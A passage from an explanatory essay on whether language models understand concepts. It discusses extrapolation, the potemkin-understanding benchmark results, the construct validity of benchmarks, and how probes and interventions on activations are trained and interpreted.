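where the left side is the length of the hypothesis plus that of the data described in terms of it, and L(D) is the length of the data written out in full. A table of falling distances gets longer with every new observation, so it compresses nothing.

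People also argue about whether a model understands by arguing about how far from its training data it can succeed. A system *interpolates* when it handles new inputs within the range of its training data, and *extrapolates* when it handles inputs outside that range. Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked for nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. Marcus took this as a sign that such networks interpolate but fail to extrapolate.

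Whether a model extrapolates depends on how extrapolation is defined. Balestriero and colleagues count a prediction as interpolation only if the input lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. An input with hundreds of values almost never lies there, because a single value more extreme than any in training puts it outside. By that definition, modern networks almost always extrapolate. François Chollet objects that natural data occupy only a small, structured part of the space of possible inputs. Photographs of faces, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. A new face can lie between familiar faces within that structure even if it lies outside the convex hull. Freeborn thinks both descriptions are probably right, and suspects that networks do poorly on inputs entirely outside the structure.

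Success on new cases is good evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had only stored old answers would get new cases right only by luck. It is weaker evidence that a model has found the right pattern. An image classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them, which is a real pattern in the photographs and compresses them well. It would pass a test on new photographs from the same farms but fail on a cow at the beach. Freeborn therefore thinks the two proxies capture something important about understanding but are not enough on their own.

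### Exams written for people

Many benchmarks borrow questions from exams for people, such as the Advanced Placement (AP) exams that American high-school students take. Teachers infer a lot from a few such questions, although a student could in theory misunderstand the subject in countless ways. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get all her examples wrong in the same way.

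"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" states its argument formally. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f: X → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f\* on every string in S must be f\* itself. A person who gets the keystone questions right has therefore understood the concept.

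Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is five, eight, five, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner could show someone a poem with the pattern five, eight, five and ask whether it is a haiku. People with either misconception will say yes, so any person who says no understands what a haiku is. But a model might have learned that a haiku needs the pattern five, seven, five and must also mention a frog. It would also say no, but it would wrongly reject a valid haiku about snow that doesn't mention a frog.

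Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the facades of Potemkin villages. A model has it when its interpretation agrees with f\* on a keystone set but differs elsewhere. The strings on which it differs are *potemkins*. F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have. Keystones are a valid test for models when F_l = F_h, that is, when models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can.

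Mancoridis and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that human exams are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand as people do. The formal result doesn't quite support this. A model that took every poem about the weather for a haiku would have an inhuman misconception, but an examiner would still catch it if her test poem were about rain and wasn't a haiku. For the exam to be valid, every misconception a model can have must lead to at least one wrong answer. Still, people who write exams for students have no reason to check for misconceptions that no student has, so the argument is a good reason not to take a model's exam results at face value.

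### Can models use the concepts they define?

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

To find out how common such cases are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from three domains: twelve literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and eleven psychological biases. They first asked each model to define each concept, and graded 94.2% of the definitions as correct. They also set three tasks that required the models to use the concepts:

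- In *classification*, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory, and psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum for the biases.
- In *generation*, the model had to produce an example that met certain constraints. It might have to illustrate a literary technique in a text about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
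- In *editing*, the model had to change an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of wrong answers on concepts that the model defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. A model that guesses gets about half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 the score for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means about 27.5% wrong answers, whereas 0.40 on the other two tasks means 40%. The conference version of Mancoridis and colleagues' paper gives 0.44 for classification, which must be an error because it is below the rate for every individual model.

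The researchers also checked whether each model's answers were consistent. They asked the model for examples and non-examples of every concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each one fitted the concept. The *incoherence* score is again double the share of mismatches. The paper's text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.64, but the lowest overall score in its results table is 0.03. The table below converts the rates into ordinary percentages.

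| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

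Results varied widely between domains, which the averages do not show. Claude-3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists on 31% of the Reddit posts. Some of those posts may be ambiguous. In game theory, Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task, but each task had extra conditions, such as a ban on repeating any number in the table of payoffs. A model could therefore fail by breaking one of these rules rather than by misunderstanding what an equilibrium is. Each model also had only one generation task per concept, so each of these 100% failure rates is based on at most nine answers.

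A more important problem is that the study has no human baseline. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Philosophers' examples of rote learning, such as the student who memorises a textbook but understands little of it, support the objection. If a person can recite a definition without understanding it, a definition is not a keystone even for people. The post also calls the doubled rates confusing, but its correction wrongly halves the generation and editing rates as well.

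Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In a supplementary analysis, they required models to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found only modest improvements on further questions. They also list mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make. These replies are reasonable, but a comparison with people on the same tasks would have been more convincing. The study shows that these models often failed to apply concepts they could define, but it doesn't establish how unusual such failures are.

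The incoherence results are harder to explain by rote learning, because a model that disagrees with its own example must be wrong at one stage or the other. A more general version of this check used questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, since a model can also overlook its own mistakes. But the rate is a lower bound only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstood concept rather than, say, a slip in counting generations.

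All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no rerun on models from 2026 seems to have appeared. The models trained to reason at length before answering tended to be more coherent. OpenAI's o3-mini had an incoherence score of 0.03, against 0.64 for GPT-4o. But o3-mini still had a potemkin rate of 0.66 on the MMLU procedure, so its greater coherence did not carry over to that test.

More recent models still fail in ways that people don't. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six of them on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. This supports the suspicion that strengths and weaknesses combine differently in models than in people. The exam doesn't test for potemkins, because it doesn't check whether a model can first explain what a loop is.

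### A test built from a philosophical account

Mancoridis and colleagues hold that a model that misinterprets a single string has not understood the concept. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) treats understanding as a matter of degree. It builds on the account of De Regt, one of its co-authors, that scientists understand a phenomenon by explaining it with a theory they can use.

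They propose to judge understanding by what an agent can do. They see no reason why it couldn't arise from mechanisms unlike those in human brains, and note that teachers examine students by setting them questions and exercises, not by inspecting how their minds work. On their framework, the degree to which an agent understands a phenomenon depends on how well it meets three conditions, each with its own type of question:

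- The agent has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon. *What-questions* test this by asking for information, such as the charge of the electron.
- It can produce explanations that are consistent and fit the evidence. *Why-questions* test this, for instance by asking why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate.
- It can correctly infer how things would be different under other circumstances. *W-questions* test this by asking what would happen, or would have happened, if something changed.

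One w-question about a weight on a spring is what happens to the period, the time of one full oscillation, if the spring becomes stiffer. In the simplest textbook model the period is T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k the stiffness, so making the spring four times as stiff halves the period. A broader question is what happens if the spring breaks. The agent has to know that the formula doesn't cover that case.

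In Barman and colleagues' test, an agent's score depends on how many questions it answers correctly, with some questions weighted more than others. The threshold for sufficient understanding varies with the context, and they admit that experts may disagree about where to set it. An agent that could answer only what-questions or why-questions might still have a less sophisticated form of understanding. Barman and colleagues would therefore say that a model that can define a concept but not apply it has a low level of understanding, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues regard its understanding as an illusion.

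They say that scientific understanding "is, or at least involves, an ability". This leaves open whether passing their test amounts to understanding or is only evidence of it. If understanding is the ability, a lookup table like Block's that answered every possible w-question would have it. Yet they recommend keeping answers off the internet and choosing why-questions that an agent can't answer from memory. This advice makes sense even if the agent's internal mechanisms don't matter, because memorised answers are a poor guide to how it will do on questions outside the test. But then a good score on the test is only evidence of the wider ability.

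Barman and colleagues also revise a test that Krenn and colleagues proposed in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022). A teacher, who may be a machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions each separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a bad student, and that an equally confused teacher and student could pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, using different questions, and test the teacher separately. This distinguishes understanding a theory from being able to teach it.

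The 2024 paper provides a framework and calls on scientists to write the tests, but reports no scores. In November 2025, Middlebrooks wrote in *Does AI understand what it produces?* that De Regt was still extending his approach to machines.

### Does the score measure what it is named after?

Barman and colleagues explain why their questions should bear on understanding. Many benchmarks are named after an ability but come with much less argument that they measure it. Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the trait, or construct, that it is supposed to measure. Reynolds cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues that documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks.

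Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two ways a test can fall short. It can leave out part of the construct, as a chemistry exam would if it never asked students to predict a reaction. Or something irrelevant can affect the score, as the ban on repeated numbers may have done in the game theory tasks. Kearns gives further examples, such as mistakes in the answer key. In some studies, changing only the names in arithmetic problems greatly changed models' scores, which suggests that the scores did not depend on arithmetic alone.

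How questions are selected also affects what a score means. According to a University of Sydney account (2026), the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, rejected any question that leading models could already answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the benchmark came out in early 2025. That score is a poor measure of how much expert knowledge o1 lacked, because the makers had removed the questions it was likely to get right. High scores also need careful interpretation. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute the rapid rise in benchmark scores partly to better models and partly to the likely presence of test questions in training data, and ask whether passing a benchmark demonstrates reasoning.

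One way to check whether a benchmark measures understanding is to test separately the simpler abilities it seems to require. *Physics Knowledge in Frontier Models* (2025) did this for benchmarks on physical events. If models answered by understanding the scene, they should have done much better when they passed all five diagnostic subtests. Passing all five made little difference and was sometimes associated with lower accuracy, and most correct answers came from cases where the model had passed only three or four. The paper's explanation is that the models used shortcuts. Another possibility is that the main questions didn't require every ability the subtests measured, in which case the subtests themselves have a validity problem.

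Another approach is to combine many benchmarks in the hope that their flaws will cancel out. Psychologists infer a few underlying abilities from correlations between people's scores on different tests. Kearns finds that this method works badly for language models because larger models do better on almost everything, so the main "ability" it extracts mostly reflects size. Kearns instead proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. This statistical model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the methods computer scientists usually use. Its estimates therefore summarise performance better, but calling any of them a measure of understanding requires a further argument.

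Comparisons between models may be safer than absolute claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. When researchers collected a new set of images by the same procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. So it can be reasonable to conclude that one model classifies images better than another without trusting either score as a measure of how well that model would do elsewhere.

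Even a valid score applies only to the system tested. Reynolds describes companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds argues more generally that two well-supported inferences don't always combine into a third. One study might show that a model reasons well about legal texts in a benchmark, and another that lawyers catch most errors in a particular product. Neither shows how the product will perform if it uses a different model or if the lawyers have less time.

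Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that claims about hidden traits such as reasoning require a theory of the trait and test questions that represent the behaviour the theory connects with it. They doubt that anyone has such a theory for language models, and they advise against simply giving models tests designed for humans. Barman and colleagues can offer De Regt's account as their theory, since it describes understanding in terms of what scientists can do. A researcher who thinks understanding depends on what a model represents has to look inside the model to find out how its answers are connected to its representations.

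## What does a probe show about what a model understands?

Researchers studying a model's internals often start with a probe, because probes take little compute to train and give a single score. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses probes to test whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. People have debated whether a system trained on probabilities can do this since Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that being grammatical is different from being probable. The paper looks for the distinction in models' activations for whole sentences, and argues that finding it there is stronger evidence than the probabilities the models assign. The strength of that evidence depends on the conclusion being drawn, because a successful probe supports some claims about a model much better than others.

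### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. She freezes the model, which means that its weights stay fixed while she trains the probe. She then runs a few thousand sentences through it and records the activation for one word in each sentence at a chosen layer. Call this list of numbers h. Using labels that say whether each word is a noun or a verb, she fits a linear score

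s(h) = w · h + b,

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. To compute w · h, she multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until nouns mostly score above zero and verbs mostly score below it. Finally, she tests the probe on words that she left out of the training data.

If each activation had only two numbers, she might get w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A word with the activation (3, 1) would score 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe would classify it as a noun. A word with the activation (1, 3) would score 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the probe would classify it as a verb. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

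Researchers report the result as a percentage of correct answers or as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen noun scores higher than a randomly chosen verb. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every noun scores above every verb.

A high score can lead people to make any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it needs besides a high score |
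|---|---|
| The information is present in the activations | A test on new inputs, and a comparison with simpler sources of the same information |
| The model represents the property | Evidence that the activations stand for this property and not for something that usually accompanies it |
| The model uses the property | A change to the activations that alters the model's output in the way the claim predicts |
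| The model understands the subject | An account of what understanding requires, and evidence that the model meets it |

The word "represents" causes confusion here because many machine-learning researchers call any activation a representation. In that sense, saying that a model represents something adds almost nothing to saying that the information is present. Philosophers usually mean more by the word, and some hold that a system represents a property only if it also uses the information.

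### Is the information there?

Information theory gives this question a precise form. Let T be the property, such as a word's part of speech, and R the activation. The entropy H(T) measures how uncertain someone is about T before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) measures how uncertain she is afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information*:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly for a real model, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that a probe gives an upper bound on it, because the probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is never lower than H(T | R). If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit, so a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.75 bits about the distinction.

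So a good probe shows that the activations contain the information, at least for inputs like those in the test. But we may learn little about the model from this. The model computes its activations from the sentence, and no computation can add information about a word's part of speech that the sentence lacked. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same activations. In principle, then, one could recover the whole sentence, and any grammatical information in it, from the activations, just as one could from a network that only copied its input.

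Their experiments show how much a probe's results can depend on the words themselves, regardless of context. They compared BERT, an early language model, with a control that gave each word the same list of numbers in every context. Most words have the same part of speech wherever they appear, so BERT was estimated to provide more information about parts of speech than the control in only five of eleven languages. Context matters more for the grammatical relations between words. There, BERT did better in all eleven languages, but provided at most 12% more information than the control.

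A probe can also score well partly because it has learned the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as a noun. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which one goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its performance on the real task minus its performance on the control task. Suppose one probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the arbitrary labels, while another gets 95% and 65%. Their selectivities are 5 and 30 points, so by this standard the second probe gives better evidence about the activations despite its lower score on parts of speech.

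Pimentel and colleagues argue that if the aim is to estimate how much information the activations carry, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complicated it is. In terms of information, they see no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer. They are right about the quantity they define, but most people who train probes want to know whether the model has made the information easy to extract. A large probe could work out parts of speech from the words alone, without the model's activations, so its success would not be evidence that the model had done so. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that researchers need a better definition of how easy information is to extract.

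Another useful comparison is with an untrained network. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for testing so many spots at once. According to Méloux and colleagues, probing and several other interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible findings in networks with random weights. If a probe works almost as well on an untrained network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence that training taught the network anything about the property. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every finding against an explicit alternative explanation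 of this kind.

### What does the score follow?

Even a probe that passes these checks may not measure what its name suggests. Klein (2026) shows why with a small example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let T be the property the probe is supposed to measure and N a *nuisance*, a different property that correlates with T. T could be whether a restaurant review praises the service and N whether it praises the food, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One probe's score is T, and another's is T + 0.5N.

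| Service praised (T) | Food praised (N) | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.5 |

Both probes give every review that praises the service a higher score than every review that doesn't, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if someone edits a review to praise the food and changes nothing else, the score T + 0.5N goes up even though the reviewer's opinion of the service is the same. This is also true if 0.5 is replaced with any other number between 0 and 1. No test of how well the scores separate the two classes could reveal this difference between the probes.

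To see how much this matters, Klein trained probes on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One set of inputs was short biographies of surgeons and nurses, with occupation as the target and gender as the nuisance. In the most lopsided training samples, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the proportions in the original data. For each model, Klein built 70 ordinary probes, using several methods at seven layers. Another language model edited 1,561 biographies, changing only the first name, pronouns and other gendered words. That model and a second one checked the edits, and Klein kept the 93% that both accepted.

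The probes distinguished surgeons from nurses almost perfectly. On Qwen, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.998, and 65 of the 70 were statistically equivalent to it. But when only the gender changed, the scores of these equivalent probes moved by 0.09 to 0.42 of the average gap between surgeons and nurses. On Gemma, the range was 0.11 to 0.33. If nurses scored 0 on average and surgeons 1, changing a nurse from female to male could raise the score to about 0.42. That is still closer to the nurses' average, so the probe would classify the nurse correctly even though its "occupation" score depended heavily on gender.

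The effects were even larger for restaurant reviews. For the Qwen service probes that matched the best one, rewriting only the reviewer's comments about the food moved the score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap. Across settings, a higher AUROC sometimes went with more sensitivity to the nuisance and sometimes with less, so researchers can't use AUROC to tell which kind of probe they have.

Much of the problem came from the probes' training data. In product reviews, customers write "I" or "my" about equally often whether or not they liked the product. When Klein selected training reviews so that these words appeared mostly with negative opinions, probes for negative opinion started to respond to the words. Without this correlation in the training data, the average effect of the nuisance mostly disappeared for product reviews and biographies, but some of it remained for restaurants. The models never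 changed, so we can't conclude from the biased probes that Qwen confuses surgeons with men.

Researchers can reduce the problem without making edited texts if they have labels for the nuisance. Klein tested probes on cases that go against the correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses, and also tried removing differences associated with gender from the activations before training. When Klein chose the probe with the highest AUROC on Qwen's biographies, the average shift was 0.22. Using both remedies reduced the shift to 0.03 and lowered AUROC by only 0.002.

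Klein claims only that decodability is an unreliable guide to whether a probe ignores a particular nuisance, not that probes are invalid. A probe that passes the test for gender could still respond to something nobody thought to check. The study covers only linear probes on two fairly small models, and language models rather than people checked most of the edits. Klein measured how the probe's score changes with the text, not how the model's answers depend on the score, so the study doesn't show what a model does with the information.

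Shen, Chrupała and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address a related problem by predicting a model's activations from many properties at once, instead of predicting one property from the activations. This makes it easier to see what each property contributes when several are correlated. They found that grammar and vocabulary contributed independently. This is better evidence that a model's activations reflect grammar as such, though it still isn't evidence that the model uses grammar.

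### When does information become a representation?

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property, and describes an experiment for each. The criteria draw on ideas common among philosophers of cognitive science. Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

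- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. The test is to train a successful probe.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task. The test is to *ablate* the property, which means making the activations less informative about it while leaving everything else as it was, and to see whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can be wrong about the property. The test is to *correct* an activation that seems to be wrong, and to see whether the output improves in the expected way.

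Removing information from a model is evidence that the model used it only if the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. A researcher then tries to remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probabilities change to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If they instead become 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the answer may be worse for the task, but the model still treats the subject as singular. So the researcher has evidently disturbed something other than what she meant to.

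Ablation is difficult because the same activation carries information about many properties. Removing information about whether the nouns are singular or plural could also scramble information about which noun is the subject, and the model would then make mistakes for a different reason. Harding therefore recommends training extra probes for other properties and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same after the ablation.

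*Amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, is an early version of the test for use. It starts with a linear probe and removes from each activation the part that the probe depends on. For a single probe with weights w, the new activation is

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

With the weights (2, −1) from the earlier example, the noun's activation (3, 1) becomes (1, 2) and the verb's activation (1, 3) becomes (1.4, 2.8). Both now score −1, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. A new probe might still find the difference in another direction, so the researchers train one, remove what it depends on, and repeat until linear probes fail. They then run the rest of the model on the altered activations and check whether its predictions get worse than they do when the same number of random directions is removed. Elazar and colleagues' paper is one of several that Klein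 cites for the point that a probe can be accurate without reflecting what the model uses.

Harding regards amnesic probing as a rough approximation to ablation. A non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the target property after the procedure, so the rest of the model might be able to as well, even if its performance doesn't drop. The procedure can also remove information about other properties whose directions overlap with that of the target property, and a drop in performance may be due to that loss instead.

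Harding also has an answer to the dispute over control tasks. A probe can stand in for the model's later layers, which have to extract the information in their own way. If those layers are unlikely to do this by memorising words, a probe that memorises is a bad stand-in, however accurate it is. This seems a better reason to prefer selective probes than a general taste for simplicity, because it ties the choice of probe to what the model could be doing.

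### Why should a representation be able to be wrong?

Philosophers care about the possibility of error partly because it separates a state that stands for something from one that is only correlated with it. Dark clouds carry information about rain, but they aren't wrong if no rain comes, whereas a fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong when the tank is empty. The possibility of error also lets philosophers explain failures as well as successes. For example, the gauge's error explains why the driver ran out of petrol.

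Harding illustrates this with an imagined case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. It made this mistake only if its activations generally carry information about nouns and verbs, and this activation leads the later layers to treat a noun as a verb. If the activations carried no such information, the model would be failing to represent parts of speech, which is a different problem. To test the explanation, a researcher would shift the activation until probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, without changing its other properties, and check whether BERT now rated the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. A probe that outputs "verb" is not enough evidence, because the probe could be misclassifying the activation.

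*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) accepts Harding's information criterion and has similar requirements about use, but rejects the error criterion. Yetman holds that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The behaviour needn't succeed. Someone who holds a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. And a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them as well as a perfect map would.

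These examples count against Harding's test more than against the criterion itself. Correcting the side streets on the map wouldn't help the driver on the highway, so a researcher who looked only for better driving would miss the error. But the criterion requires only that error be possible, and the map is wrong about the side streets.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner can get between any two points in the city, not just how she makes one trip. This matters for understanding, since most philosophers expect a person who understands something to be able to apply it to new cases. A researcher who finds that a model uses information about parts of speech to judge grammar should check whether it also uses that information when it translates or corrects a text.

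### Information that a model doesn't use

Experiments that combine probes with interventions have found several cases where the two methods give different results. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* studies small networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets, such as "(()())", which are a convenient test because their correct structure is always known. Probes can predict both how deeply nested a position is and which bracket the network has to close next, but the two kinds of information differ in how much they affect what the network does.

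A probe can also pick up a different decision from the one researchers intend to measure. Suppose a model reasons in writing about several candidate answers, and a probe predicts its final answer from its activations halfway through. Those activations might reflect the model's eventual choice, or only the candidate it is about to mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers took an activation from just before the model mentioned one candidate and replaced it with one from just before it mentioned another. The swap strongly affected which candidate the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The experiment was exploratory, and the paper's main planned intervention failed a check on its own setup, so it doesn't settle where the model makes its decision. But it shows how easily researchers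 could mistake a signal about the next mention for a signal about the final answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), adding a probe's direction to the activations changed a model's error rate no more than adding random directions did. An early summary seemed to show an effect, with errors rising from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%, but only because it pooled three types of examples. Two types had almost no errors and one had about 94%, and these rates stayed the same whatever the researchers added. Without the breakdown by type and the comparison with random directions, it might have seemed that the model uses what the probe found.

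Logical validity is a harder case. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All fish can fly, salmon are fish, so salmon can fly" is valid, although its conclusion is absurd. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, even though roses are flowers. People often confuse validity with plausibility, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds that language models do too. Plausibility influenced the judgements of all ten models tested when they answered immediately. When they reasoned step by step first, they were less biased and each got more than 89% right.

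*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* reports that both properties were linearly decodable from the models' activations, but along similar directions. Adding the plausibility direction biased the models' judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction biased their judgements of plausibility. The closer the two directions were in a model, the more plausibility distorted its judgements of validity. A correction that separated the directions made the models more accurate. Unlike the mixture in Klein's biographies, most of which disappeared with better training data for the probe, this one affected what the models themselves judged to be valid, as the interventions showed. A researcher could not have learned from a successful validity probe alone that these models often judged plausibility instead.

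*When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026), by Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, also studies logical validity. It compares internal representations with behaviour and adds causal tests. Klein groups it with Elazar and colleagues' work as support for the view that a model need not use the information a probe can detect.

But a model does sometimes use the information a probe detects. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examines models that judge whether a piece of reasoning is valid. The researchers replaced activations at one layer at a time with activations from an invalid answer. In one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, this often reversed the verdict at the layers where probes detected validity most accurately. Replacing activations at the earliest layers also often reversed it, but that is much like replacing the text. A high probe score is therefore a reasonable way to choose where to intervene,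 though it doesn't reveal in advance what the intervention will show.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks a representation. *Before the Choice* (2026) tests whether a model choosing between two actions has information about both in its activations beforehand. The model was good enough at the task, but a probe for what would have followed the action it didn't choose got only 2.0% right on a strict measure. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's actual choice, but no activations, got 19.5%. The paper warns against concluding that the model had no such representation, because a later check showed that the probe missed some of the differences it was supposed to detect.

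What a probe shows also depends on the method used to read the activations, which is why *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* calls decodability "a property of a reader." A *function vector*, for example, is a pattern that researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a certain task. According to *Steerable but Not Decodable*, such vectors can produce the intended behaviour more than 90% of the time, yet translating them into words with the model's own output step gives nonsense. A pattern can therefore control a model's behaviour without being readable by a common method, though this result doesn't show that every trained probe would fail.

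### From a representation to understanding

A probe on its own supports only the weakest of the four claims, that the information is present in a form that kind of probe can extract. Tests for nuisances give better grounds for saying which property the activations reflect, but showing that the model uses the information, or represents it in Harding's sense, requires an intervention.

Passing all of Harding's tests would not settle whether a model understands. A probe could read the time from the internal state of either LOOK-UP or EQUATION, the two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls, and erasing the time would ruin the predictions of both. If a fault made either program register two seconds as three, correcting it would improve the answer. So both programs could represent the time in Harding's sense and use it to predict the distance. Dr Decode thinks that only EQUATION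 understands falling objects, because of how it gets from the time to the distance, and a probe for the time doesn't show how a program does that.

On Dellsén's account, understanding a phenomenon requires grasping how its parts depend on one another, but a probe for nouns in a language model finds one part and not how it relates to the others. A researcher could train more probes, for subjects, verbs and agreement, and still not know whether the model connects them correctly. On an ability-based account, the model would have to handle new sentences, and a probe would mainly suggest which ones it might get wrong.

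Friedman and Duede (2026) similarly argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that matching directions or circuits to beliefs, desires and intentions is too fragile a method by itself. They want researchers to combine it with demanding tests of behaviour in many realistic contexts. For the model that judges grammar, researchers would check whether the activations that a probe labels "ungrammatical" also lead the model to correct a student's essay, reject a bad translation and avoid the same mistake in its own writing.

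## What do interventions and reverse-engineered circuits add?

The information a probe detects may have no effect on what the network does. Similarly, if the lights in an office building are on whenever the heating is, someone across the street can use the lights to tell whether the heating is on, but switching them off won't make the rooms any colder. In an intervention, researchers change the network's activations and keep the input the same, so any difference in the output must come from their change.

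How much researchers learn from an intervention depends on how specific their prediction was. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but the edit pushed it far outside its normal range, and many different internal arrangements could make a model talk more about a bridge. Board games allow more specific predictions, because the rules determine exactly which moves become legal or illegal when a piece changes colour.

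### A network that saw only lists of moves

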